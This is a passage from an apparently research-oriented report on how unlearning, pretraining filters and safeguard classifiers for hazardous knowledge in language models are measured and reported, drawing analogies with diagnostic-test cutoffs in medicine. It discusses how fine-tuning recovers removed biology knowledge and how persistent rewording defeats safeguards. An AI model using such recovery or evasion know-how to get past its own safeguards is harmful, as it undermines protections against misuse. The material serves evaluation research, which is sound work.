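*Selective cutoff reporting in studies of the accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (Neupane, Levis and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with a larger dataset of 30 PHQ-9 studies and 11,773 participants, and found a milder distortion. At cutoffs below the standard one, published results understated sensitivity by a median of 6 percentage points, and at cutoffs above it they overstated sensitivity by a median of 7. Sensitivity still showed the impossible rise between cutoffs of 10 and 11, but only from 0.82 to 0.83. Most of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero, so the evidence for any single cutoff is weak, though the overall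 pattern matches the earlier one. The distortion may have been milder because reporting improved over the years, or because the new selection of studies left out six of the original 13.

Neupane and colleagues also studied the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers. It has no single standard cutoff, and studies commonly report results for several values between 10 and 13. In 19 studies, the published results were close to the full results at cutoffs up to 13. Above 13, the published results overstated sensitivity by a median of 14 points. However, few studies had published results for those cutoffs, and only one had for the two highest. Neupane and colleagues think this custom of reporting several cutoffs explains why selective reporting was less pronounced than for the PHQ-9. If so, an agreed set of operating points that everyone reports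 would prevent much of the harm from selective reporting, even without complete curves.

Results for unreported cutoffs are difficult to recover later. Some statistical models can fill them in, but those that Levis and colleagues considered in 2017 assume that results are missing at random, and here they are missing because of what they would have shown. Collecting the raw data works, but it takes years of correspondence and depends on researchers having kept their files. Publishing everything at the start is much easier. For a questionnaire with 28 possible scores, an appendix can list the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at every cutoff. For a blood test with a continuous result, researchers can release the data.

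### What the reporting guidelines require

Medicine has had a standard for reporting studies of diagnostic tests since 2003, called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). The current version, from 2015, has 30 items. Item 12a of *The STARD reporting checklist*, as published by the EQUATOR Network, requires studies to give the "definition of and rationale for test positivity cut-offs", "distinguishing prespecified from exploratory" cutoffs.

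An author can satisfy this item by reporting a single cutoff and saying honestly where it came from. The item doesn't require results at other cutoffs, and Neupane and colleagues argue that STARD should add that requirement for tests with ordered scores. Item 23 comes closer, because it requires a table of test results against the true diagnoses but allows authors to give the distribution of test results instead. If they give the number of ill and healthy people at each score, a reader can calculate the sensitivity and specificity at every cutoff, whereas a two-by-two table allows this only at the cutoff they chose.

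*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the standard to medical tests that use AI, such as a program that looks for disease in a scan. After a consultation with more than 240 people, it added or modified 18 items, which cover such things as the source of the data, how developers trained and tested the system, and whether it is biased. Its item on cutoffs, 15c, has the same wording as item 12a apart from a hyphen. So even the newest standard requires a justification for the cutoff but not a full curve, although developers of AI systems can easily generate a score for every case.

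STARD is for authors, while reviewers use a set of tools called QUADAS to judge how far they can trust a published study. The second version includes a question on whether the authors fixed the cutoff in advance, but as Levis and colleagues pointed out in 2017, reviewers can only go by what the authors write. They give the example of a meta-analysis of D-dimer, a blood test for clots, in which study authors described 76 cutoffs for the same type of test as chosen in advance, ranging from 40 to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre. It seems unlikely that all of them were really chosen in advance.

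Reviewers use QUADAS-3, the latest version, to rate individual accuracy estimates. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, they should make separate assessments when a study has several estimates or test settings that matter to their question. This should suit studies that report many cutoffs, because a prespecified result and one picked afterwards can receive different ratings. With QUADAS-C, a companion tool for comparing two tests, reviewers judge each test and also answer questions about the comparison, such as whether the same patients took both.

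Compliance with these requirements is poor. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* (Nassar, Levis and colleagues, 2022) checked 106 studies published between January 2018 and May 2021 against STARD. For item 12a, 74 studies (70%) reported inadequately, six gave part of the information and 26 gave all of it. Only two studies fully reported the table of results that item 23 requires, and 103 reported part of it. On average, studies adequately reported 11.5 of 34 items and sub-items.

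None of the 106 reported where to find its full protocol, and only three gave a registration number. Without either, readers cannot check a claim that a cutoff was prespecified. Lack of awareness of the guideline seems to be part of the problem, since only two of the 49 studies that Neupane and colleagues examined cited STARD. Nassar and colleagues want journals to enforce it. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists the length of the new AI version as a possible barrier to use, so adoption may be even harder.

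### Where AI safety has the same problem

Some AI researchers already use the Youden index without calling it that. The checkpoint rule in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* maximises r − f, the average retain score minus the average forget score. If both scores run from 0 to 1, retention is r and removal is 1 − f, and so

r − f = removal + retention − 1

This is the same formula with removal in place of sensitivity and retention in place of specificity. It has the same built-in value judgement, and choosing the checkpoint that maximises it on a small test set will overstate performance in the same way.

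A score of 41 out of 150, as in the unlearning experiment on mathematics problems, has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If researchers try three settings that are truly equally good, with independent errors of this size, and report only the best result, then by a rough calculation they will overstate the removal by about 3 points on average. With 27 settings, the number of tuning trials that Dorna and colleagues gave each method, the overstatement is about 7 points, the same as for a depression study with 100 participants.

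Real overstatements are probably smaller. Researchers usually test all the settings on the same questions, so the settings share some of the error, and that part can't favour one over another. Many AI test sets also have thousands of questions, while the depression studies had a few dozen cases. A larger test set doesn't remove the luck involved in training, though. If two runs with the same settings and different random seeds give different models, picking the better one still overstates how well those settings work.

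The pooling problem also applies to unlearning, where it can produce the same kind of false trend as the impossible rise in the PHQ-9 data. Two groups might test the same unlearning method at a weak and a strong setting, each on a different model. On the first model, wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap heavily, and the two settings lose 5% and 12% of retention. On the second, they lose 1% and 3%. The average loss is 3% at the weak setting and 7.5% at the strong one. If each group publishes only the setting it considers the better tradeoff, the first might publish the weak setting and the second the strong one. Anyone who combines the two papers will then find a loss of 5% at the weak setting and 3% at the strong one, and may conclude that removing more unwanted knowledge reduces retention less.

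### Where the comparison weakens

The medical remedy takes so little work that there is hardly an argument against it, and it would take just as little for a safeguard classifier. Steering coefficients take more, because researchers have to run the model again for each setting, though they don't have to retrain it. For unlearning, they can often save checkpoints along the way. Requiring authors to report every setting they ran would add almost no work, but requiring every possible setting would be unreasonable for pretraining filters, because each result needs a new model and most of those models don't exist.

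Separate training runs also make selective reporting harder to detect. The rise in the published PHQ-9 sensitivities revealed selective reporting because sensitivity can't rise with the cutoff when the same patients are scored at every cutoff. Separately trained models can produce a similar reversal by chance, so an odd-looking curve doesn't prove that anyone omitted results.

The axes also differ. Sensitivity and specificity are both shares of people, so adding them makes some sense, and a useless test scores zero on the Youden index. Many AI papers measure removal as a percentage of questions and retention as perplexity, and the sum of those two numbers is meaningless. Combining them can mislead even when both are percentages. In the previous section's invented example, method B removed 75% of the target capability at a 6% loss and 92% at a 12% loss. Subtracting loss from removal gives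 69 and 80, which ranks the stronger setting higher despite twice the loss.

But suppose the losses were points on a four-choice exam, where the model scores 55% before the intervention and guessing scores 25%. A loss of 6 or 12 points is then 20% or 40% of the model's 30-point margin over guessing. The index becomes 55 for the weaker setting and 52 for the stronger one, so the weaker setting now ranks higher, although the model hasn't changed.

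Medicine has a version of this difficulty, because the best cutoff on a depression questionnaire depends on how researchers decide who is depressed. Across the combined studies, the best PHQ-9 cutoff was 10 when they used semistructured interviews and 8 when they used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can conduct. Still, either kind of interview classifies each person as depressed or not, independently of the questionnaire. There is no comparable reference for how much virology knowledge remains in a model, and different tests of the same model can give widely different results.

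The largest difference is that people who want to misuse a model will adapt to its safeguards. A patient normally fills in the questionnaire once and doesn't want to defeat it, but someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot can reword the request and try again. If a safeguard catches a share s of harmful requests, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − sᵏ. For 20 attempts, this gives the following.

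| Harmful requests caught | Chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Maximizing the Youden index would mean accepting 95% sensitivity instead of 99% to reduce false alarms by five points. But the higher sensitivity cuts a persistent attacker's chance of success from 64% to 18%. The true chances may be higher, because real attempts are not independent and attackers can learn from failures and share the wordings that work. If an unlearned model's parameters are public, attackers can also retrain it to recover what the developer removed. A curve measured on a fixed list of questions captures none of this, however many cutoffs it includes. Researchers would have to measure the curve again for each kind of attack they are worried about, since the best setting against naive requests may be a poor choice against determined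 attackers.

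## Choosing what the axes measure

The shape of a tradeoff curve depends on the tests used to produce it. Before plotting one, researchers have to choose a measure of removal, at least one measure of retention, and a scale for each.

### Three measures of removal

Loss on the target text is a model's average error in predicting each next token (a word or word fragment). It detects small changes at weak settings, when the model may still answer every question correctly, and it doesn't require anyone to write questions. But it has no natural end point. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, followed a model through gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to predict the target text badly. The model's loss kept rising after it had lost all ability to reproduce the text. On a plot with loss as the removal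 axis, this later rise would look like further removal, though it mostly reflected damage to the rest of the model.

Multiple-choice accuracy has a clear end point, the score from pure guessing. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered one model's score on the biosecurity questions from 71.0% to 27.8%. Relative to the starting score this is a fall of 61%, but the model lost 94% of its margin over guessing. The second figure comes from

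removal = (s₀ − s) / (s₀ − c)

where s₀ is the score before the intervention, s the score after it, and c the chance score, here 25%.

The correction matters most when starting scores differ. Another of their models began at 41.5% on the cybersecurity questions. Complete removal would bring scores down to chance, which is a 40% drop from that score but a 65% drop from the 71.0% biosecurity score, so an uncorrected axis makes equally complete removals look unequal. One cybersecurity score ended at 23.0%, below chance, possibly because of random variation or a bias toward one answer letter.

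Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model needs to see before it can finish the rest word for word. Suppose that the answer has n tokens. The researcher gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the answer, and finds the smallest k, written k*, at which the model completes the remainder exactly. Then

extraction strength = 1 − k*/n

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs the whole answer, its extraction strength is 0. Researchers average this over all the answers in a set. A low average is good on the forget set and a high one is good on the retain set, so both axes can use the same unit.

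### How Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength

Wang and colleagues compared five candidate measures: perplexity, extraction strength, two measures of overlap with the correct wording, and the divergence between the unlearned model's predictions and the original model's. They applied each measure to models from 24 combinations of base model, unlearning method and amount of data to forget, then tried four ways of recovering the lost knowledge and measured again. They also proposed a way to equalise retention by mixing an unlearned model's parameters with the original model's.

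They didn't expect the scores to stay the same, but they wanted a model that looked better than another before the attempt to look better afterwards too. For each measure they therefore calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores before (a) and after (b):

r = covariance(a, b) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b)

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Extraction strength kept the strongest correlation under the two kinds of recovery attempt that disturbed the scores most, and its correlation was close to perplexity's under the other two. The test left out multiple-choice accuracy because someone has to write the questions for each task, so it doesn't show that extraction strength is better than multiple-choice accuracy.

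Two later comparisons mostly agree. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 models, half with the target facts and half without, and checked how well each of 12 measures told the two halves apart and whether its results for unlearned models held after compression and retraining. Extraction strength scored highest overall, at 0.85 out of 1. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 measures with a stricter version of this test. Extraction strength was the best of those that use only the model's output (0.875), but two that examine its internal states did better (0.902 and 0.951). Both of those require a second model trained without the target data, which developers rarely have for hazardous knowledge, and the paper itself proposed the top-scoring one.

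All three studies used TOFU, the questions about fictitious authors, so they provide little evidence about virology or computer security. The ranking can also change with the kind of model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-MMUnlearning* that BLEU, another measure of word overlap, was the most reliable of 13 measures for models that handle images and text. However, their software's list of measures doesn't include extraction strength.

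Extraction strength counts only exact wording, which is a weakness for safety work. Before any unlearning, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.80 on the original answers and 0.40 on paraphrases. A model could explain a dangerous procedure in its own words and score 0. Extraction strength therefore suits memorised text, such as private records or copyrighted books. For hazardous knowledge, chance-corrected accuracy is probably the better main axis, supplemented by loss at weak settings where accuracy hasn't moved yet.

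### Why a broad benchmark is not enough for retention

Most papers measure retention with a broad test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Unlearning tends to do the most damage in subjects close to its target, and a broad average dilutes that damage. Zhu and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from a Mistral model with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal states on the forget set. The model's MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 56.9%, which cut its margin over random guessing by 8%. The margin fell by 26% in college biology and 41% in college medicine.

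In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) studied this damage directly. They had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set, such as questions about the safe handling of chemicals or the medical uses of drugs. These questions test what they call adjacent knowledge. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. They measured general ability with MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions graded in a similar way. The table shows results over the course of one run of LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, used to unlearn 50 harmful examples.

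| Training steps | Share of answers still harmful | Adjacent knowledge | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | – | 7.26 | 6.70 |
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 5.08 |

By step 600 the model had lost nearly all of its harmful behaviour and very little adjacent knowledge. Over the next 140 steps the adjacent score halved, and the share of adjacent questions with the lowest possible grade rose from 0.6% to 38.5%. If the harm figures come from one answer per example, those steps removed only the last two harmful answers out of 50. Ko and colleagues used the step 740 checkpoint for their main results because they had decided to train until no harmful answers remained. A developer who could tolerate harmful answers on 4% of examples could have stopped at step 600 and kept much more of the adjacent knowledge.

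MT-bench also fell by about a quarter in this run, so a careful reader would have noticed that something was wrong. In other runs it barely fell, even though adjacent knowledge dropped sharply. With RMU, MT-bench went from 7.26 to 6.96 while adjacent knowledge went from 7.85 to 4.50. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU, this time updating all the model's parameters, MT-bench went from 6.70 to 6.62 and adjacent knowledge from 7.33 to 5.24. These LLMU figures are averages over three training seeds, and the adjacent knowledge scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

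Papers should therefore plot two retention curves against the same removal axis, one for general ability and one for adjacent knowledge. If the adjacent-knowledge curve starts to fall well before the general-ability curve, a developer can see a loss of knowledge that the broad benchmark alone would not show.

Researchers still have to decide where the target knowledge ends and adjacent knowledge begins. For the biology experiment, Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 questions and kept 105 after discarding those that were invalid or answerable from the forget set. They discarded so many because the forget set consisted of research papers full of ordinary biology. A stricter or looser filter would have given a different curve, so authors should publish the questions.

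The test questions also have to stay out of training. When LLMU used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as its retain set, the model's score on that test rose from 0.560 to 0.607 while its other abilities declined.

Ko and colleagues also trained a separate model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The questions it found often had nothing to do with the unlearning target, and in the RMU experiment 98.7% of them received the lowest grade. Because the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, this result shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The questions are useful for finding faults, but performance on them is unsuitable as an axis.

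### What a change of scale can and cannot alter

Researchers can often choose between scales that carry the same information, such as loss and perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. Switching scales can't change which measured points dominate which, because a higher loss always means a higher perplexity. But it can greatly change the shape of the curve. A rise in perplexity from 2 to 4 and a rise from 20 to 40 both add 0.69 nats of loss, but the second looks ten times as large on a perplexity axis. A curve that is straight on a loss axis may seem to bend sharply on a perplexity axis, so the point where a curve appears to turn depends partly on the scale.

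Each axis is easier to interpret with two reference points marked on it, the original model and a model that never learned the target (or pure guessing, if no such model exists). Without the second, more forgetting always looks better. On the 0-to-1 forgetting scale that Dorna and colleagues used, a model trained without the target data scored 0.31, while the unlearning method GradDiff reached 0.97. Forgetting more than the reference model does no harm in itself when the goal is to prevent misuse, though it often damages other abilities. But it is a failure when the goal is to hide whether the model ever saw the data, which is why GradDiff did so badly on privacy.

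### Durability as a third axis

A removal score describes the model at the time of the test. Durability is how much of that removal remains after a stated effort to undo it. The correlation test for choosing a removal measure doesn't measure durability, since r would still be 1 if every model regained the same amount of knowledge. For a model with public parameters, durability may matter more than the initial score.

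Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, measured forgetting, durability and usefulness together for six unlearning methods on three models. Many of their questions were multi-hop, meaning that the model has to use the forgotten fact to reach another answer. For example, a model that should have forgotten a man's nationality might be asked which continent his country of citizenship is in. Measured forgetting depended heavily on the form of the question. On one model, a method called TV reduced accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain two facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false conclusion.

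They measured durability, which they call robustness, as the share of forgotten answers that stayed forgotten after the most successful of three kinds of recovery attempt. They measured usefulness as the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, divided by the original model's score.

In the reported results for Llama-3.1-8B, a method called PALU reached 93.0% forget quality and 87.1% robustness, but the model's BBH score fell to 49.9% of the original. RMU kept 99.2% of the BBH score but forgot much less, and its robustness was only 23.7%, based on the reported recovery figures. None of the six methods did well on all three measures.

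PALU's 93.0% is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results for the same model, which put forget quality at 21.0% on direct questions and at no more than 80.6% on any type of multi-hop question. The BBH figure may also understate the damage. Some BBH tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses keeps a good part of its score, and one at half its original score may have lost much more than half its reasoning ability. High robustness can result from the same damage, because a model that can no longer reason won't recover many facts either.

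Qian and colleagues call the pattern an "impossible triangle". But they show only one setting per method and model, so a gentler version of PALU might do far better, as might a gentler version of GRU in the GraphSU comparison. Durability also depends on how much effort goes into recovery, so a durability figure means little unless researchers state that effort and keep it the same for every method.

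### Showing three or more axes

With two axes, a plot shows everything. With more, authors have to decide what to put side by side, and three formats work well.

- **Panels.** Each panel has removal on the horizontal axis and a different measure on the vertical one, such as general ability, adjacent knowledge or durability. Every panel must show the same models, with labels for the strength settings. If authors pick the best checkpoint separately for each panel, they describe a model that doesn't exist.
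- **Slices.** The authors fix a minimum for the third measure, for instance a durability of 80%, and plot removal against retention for the settings that meet it. They should choose the minimum in advance and show at least one other, because the choice can decide which method wins, as the perplexity cap could for GraphSU.
- **A full table.** It has one row per setting and one column per measure, and it lets readers build any panel or slice the authors left out.

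The radar charts that Qian and colleagues use are less suitable. Each method appears as a triangle with one corner per measure, so doubling all three scores quadruples the triangle's area. The triangles also cover each other when a chart shows more than a few settings.

Extra axes make the label "Pareto-optimal" even weaker, because more methods qualify by chance. If nine methods have random, independent scores, on average about 2.8 are nondominated on two axes, 4.8 on three and 6.4 on four. The three-axis figure comes from ranking the methods from best to worst on one axis. Only higher-ranked methods can dominate the method in place i, so it is nondominated if none of them beats it on both other axes. The chance of this is Hᵢ/i, where Hᵢ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and adding these chances for all nine methods gives about 4.8. The same argument gives the four-axis figure. Before they see the results,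 authors who measure many things should therefore name the two or three axes they will use to judge the methods.

### Why a weighted average hides the tradeoff again

Many papers avoid the problem of several axes by averaging them. Zhu and colleagues give equal weight to the percentage fall in the WMDP score and the average percentage change on three general tests. They compared several ways of making a forget set, including filtering existing text and generating a synthetic textbook. These are two of their results for Llama 3 with an unlearning method called RR.

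| | Original model | Filtered text | Synthetic textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | – | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy | 71.0% | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| Change in general ability | – | −16.6% | −4.1% |
| College biology accuracy | 74.3% | 29.4% | 73.4% |

The filtered text has the higher combined score, but the model it produced lost nearly all its college biology, while the model produced with the synthetic textbook kept it. College biology hardly affects the combined score because it is one of 57 subjects in one of three general tests, which together carry half the weight. The ranking would also reverse if forgetting had a weight below about 0.45 instead of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues used nearly the same score to choose which settings to report, so the weights influenced the individual columns too. Readers can make these comparisons because the paper includes those columns.

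Other kinds of average have the same effect. Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which penalises a very low score on any one axis. SimNPO and RMU still get nearly equal scores, 0.53 and 0.52, although SimNPO kept all of the model's usefulness and RMU kept only 61% of it. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen and colleagues report a tie for first place between one method that forgets more and another that preserves more. The tied score doesn't show this difference, which a developer needs to know to choose between them.

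## Tracing the curve

After choosing the axes, researchers need enough operating points to draw a curve. They can get these points in three ways, which differ in the resources they require and in what the resulting curve means.

| Source of the points | Cost of each additional point | What the curve describes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints saved during one training run | Disk space and one evaluation | How a single run moves along both axes as training continues |
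| New training runs at different settings | A training run and one evaluation | Finished models at different strengths |
| A coefficient varied after training | One evaluation | One trained intervention, applied more or less strongly |

The choice depends partly on the intervention, since many methods have no coefficient that developers can vary after training.

### Checkpoints from a single run

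Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) drew the curves in *Beyond Data Filtering* from saved checkpoints. They were testing Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a pretraining method that reserves a small group of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, as Wybitul and colleagues did in their entanglement experiment. Here the reserved parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Articles labelled as biology could change only these parameters. A tenth of the other articles trained the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so it learned to do without them, and the rest trained the whole model normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted whatever the model had stored there.

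SGTM is meant to handle imperfect labels. A filter that removes only biology articles would keep a botanist's biography, and the model would learn from the biology in it. With SGTM, the model already uses the reserved parameters for biology, so much of the biology it learns from the biography should be stored in them too.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with an unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on other subjects. Reported losses are averages over three runs. Deleting parameters can leave a model with extremely low probabilities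 for some words, which would exaggerate the forgetting, so the researchers fitted a simple correction to each model's output before measuring its loss.

The horizontal axis shows loss on other subjects (retain loss), and the vertical axis shows loss on biology (forget loss). An untrained model predicts everything badly, so each run starts at the top right and moves left and down as the model learns. The best corner is the top left, where the model predicts other subjects well and biology badly. Dashed lines connect points where the different methods had used the same amount of compute.

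Models on the same dashed line took equal computing to train. By the end of training, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter but also a higher loss on general subjects such as history and geography, so on those axes it neither dominated either filter nor was dominated by one. Among models equally good at general subjects, which lie on the same vertical line, SGTM had the highest biology loss along the whole curve. A second experiment targeting military topics showed the same pattern.

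Of the two filters, the strict one had the better curve when retention was measured on general subjects, but the weak one had the better curve when it was measured on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the strict filter had removed. SGTM had a better curve than either filter on both measures.

These points differ only in the amount of training. SGTM's settings stayed fixed throughout, so the points don't show the effect of applying it more or less strongly. No developer would release the early checkpoints, but the points show how much biology knowledge each method leaves in the model at a given level of general ability.

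### When the final checkpoints leave the comparison undecided

Shilov and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 64 million parameters, on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so the filter they used for comparison caught only 99% of them.

At the end of training, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, as intended, but also slightly worse at English, so neither final point dominates the other. SGTM may also simply produce a weaker model, which would be worse at Spanish for that reason alone.

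The saved checkpoints allow a comparison at equal English loss. About 80% of the way through training, the filtered model had the same English loss as the finished SGTM model. It had learned less Spanish by then than it would by the end, so this checkpoint is a harder comparison for SGTM than the final one. SGTM's Spanish loss was still higher. Shilov and colleagues found the same at every level of English loss, so SGTM has the better curve. SGTM's final Spanish loss almost equalled that of a model trained with a perfect filter.

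A further test helps explain the result. The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The SGTM model learned as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

SGTM needed all the English stories to reach a level that the filtered model reached after about four fifths of them. The difference in compute is larger, because the filter skipped nearly all the Spanish stories, so the filtered model's whole run was about half as long as SGTM's.

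In the Wikipedia experiment, checkpoints also showed that an apparent improvement wasn't real. Gradient Routing, an earlier relative of SGTM, finished with a higher biology loss than the weak filter, but mostly because it had learned less of everything. The two curves were similar, and on both axes Gradient Routing's final model was roughly where the weak filter had been after 20% of its training.

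However, a checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a finished model. Shilov and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, and models usually improve noticeably near the end, when the rate is lowest. A checkpoint at 80% lacks that improvement, so a shorter run planned to end there would probably have had lower losses. The shorter run might lie on the same curve or a slightly different one, and the only way to find out is to train it.

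### What SGTM costs

A fall in loss from 3 to 2 takes far more computing than a fall from 10 to 9, so differences in loss are hard to judge directly. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained four unfiltered models of different sizes on Wikipedia and fitted the relation

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing used in training and a and b are constants. From this they calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match each method's final loss. The compute penalty is the share of the full budget that it would save. A negative penalty means that the unfiltered model would need more than the full budget.

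| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (a high penalty is the aim) | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general subjects as 5% in its main results and in the appendix that calculates it, but 6% in the introduction and that appendix's last paragraph. Both figures understate the penalty for a developer who would otherwise use a filter. The weak filter's model matches an unfiltered one trained with 10% more compute, so SGTM is about 14% behind it (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86). By the same calculation, SGTM is about 17% behind the strict filter.

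The penalty is larger on the related subjects. SGTM's is 38%, which is much smaller than the strict filter's but more than five times the weak filter's. A developer who cares a lot about medicine might prefer the weak filter, which still removed most of the biology by this measure.

Shilov and colleagues also tested durability by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both the strict filter and SGTM. SGTM therefore took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU, though they ran RMU at only one setting.

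The finished SGTM model may have relearned biology slowly because it was slightly worse at general subjects than the filtered models. A repeat of the test controlled for this by using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models with about the same general loss as SGTM (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one). SGTM then took about as many steps as the weak filter to regain the lost biology. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so it had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially. It stayed ahead of the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps. At equal general ability, SGTM removes more biology than a weak filter, but on this evidence the removal is no more durable.

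### Retraining at several thresholds

Tracing a pretraining filter's curve properly means training a new model for each threshold. Rathi and Radford did this with 521-million-parameter models to compare filtering single tokens with filtering whole documents, at thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of the text. They used loss on medical papers to measure how much medical capability the filter removed, and loss on biology papers to measure how much biology capability the model retained.

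Token filtering had the better curve, with a lower biology loss at any given medical loss. The likely reason is that a document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. If a page about greenhouse farming mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, a document filter must either discard the text about farming or keep that sentence. A token filter can hide the medical words from the model, or let the model read them without learning to predict them, and still train on the rest. Classifier quality doesn't explain the difference, since the document classifier was, if anything, more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own.

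Every point on these curves is a fully trained model, so there is no need to guess how an unfinished run would have turned out. Training a model for each point takes a lot of compute, but smaller models make it manageable. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One of their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 12 times the compute of one with 521 million, so twelve points on the smaller model's curve take about as much compute as one large model.

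At the largest model size, they used only one threshold, the one with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall). Token filtering was still far ahead. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering was also harder to undo by fine-tuning. To regain the unfiltered model's medical loss, the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. These differences are large, but they and the exam results at this size describe only single operating points.

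The curve can also move with model size. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes at each threshold. At a given size, stricter filtering made models worse at everything, including non-medical text. But among models trained on strictly filtered text, larger ones came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. A strict threshold may therefore be a poor choice for a developer whose model size is fixed, but a good one for a developer who can train a larger model to compensate. A curve traced on small models is a reasonable guide to which thresholds to try on a large one, but the large model still needs to be tested.

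Shilov and colleagues went further by simulating a range of classifiers. In the bilingual experiment, they varied the share of Spanish stories that the classifier caught and the share of English stories that it wrongly flagged, and trained new models for each combination. The ROC curve of any real classifier is a path across this grid. SGTM forgot more Spanish than filtering did over most of the grid, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier caught all of them. SGTM also had a higher English loss over most of the grid, so here too the choice depends on how much retention a developer is willing to give up. Training this many models is practical only when they are very small.

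### Varying a coefficient after training

A coefficient that developers can change after training makes the curve much easier to trace, because testing another value requires no further training. *Neuralyzing the Trace* introduces a method with such a coefficient, called SCALPEL, and tests it on TOFU's fictitious authors. SCALPEL trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It selects the features that are much more active on text about an author the model should forget than on other text. While the model runs, SCALPEL subtracts their contribution, multiplied by the coefficient α, from the state at one layer.

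Deciding which values to test is difficult because the range can span several orders of magnitude, while most of the change happens within a small part of it. *Neuralyzing the Trace* finds that part by bisection, repeatedly splitting an interval in two.

1. Test two endpoints, one so weak that the model hardly changes and one so strong that it badly degrades the model. Each test gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct answers on the forget set and on the retain set.
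2. Sort the tested values of α and look at each pair of neighbours. Prefer pairs whose forget probabilities overlap a focus region from 0.05 to 0.70, where the tradeoffs of practical interest lie. If several pairs overlap it equally, take the one with the largest gap in forget probability.
3. Test the geometric midpoint of the chosen pair, √(α₁ × α₂), which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.
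4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or no meaningful gap remains.

Here is how six tests might go, with invented probabilities.

| Test | α | Forget probability | Reason for testing this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | weak endpoint |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.00 | strong endpoint |
| 3 | 10 | 0.20 | midpoint of 0.1 and 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | midpoint of 0.1 and 10 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.60 | midpoint of 1 and 10 |
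| 6 | 5.6 | 0.40 | midpoint of 3.2 and 10 |

Three of the six points are inside the focus region. Six evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 1,000 would have included nothing between 0.1 and 200 and missed the region.

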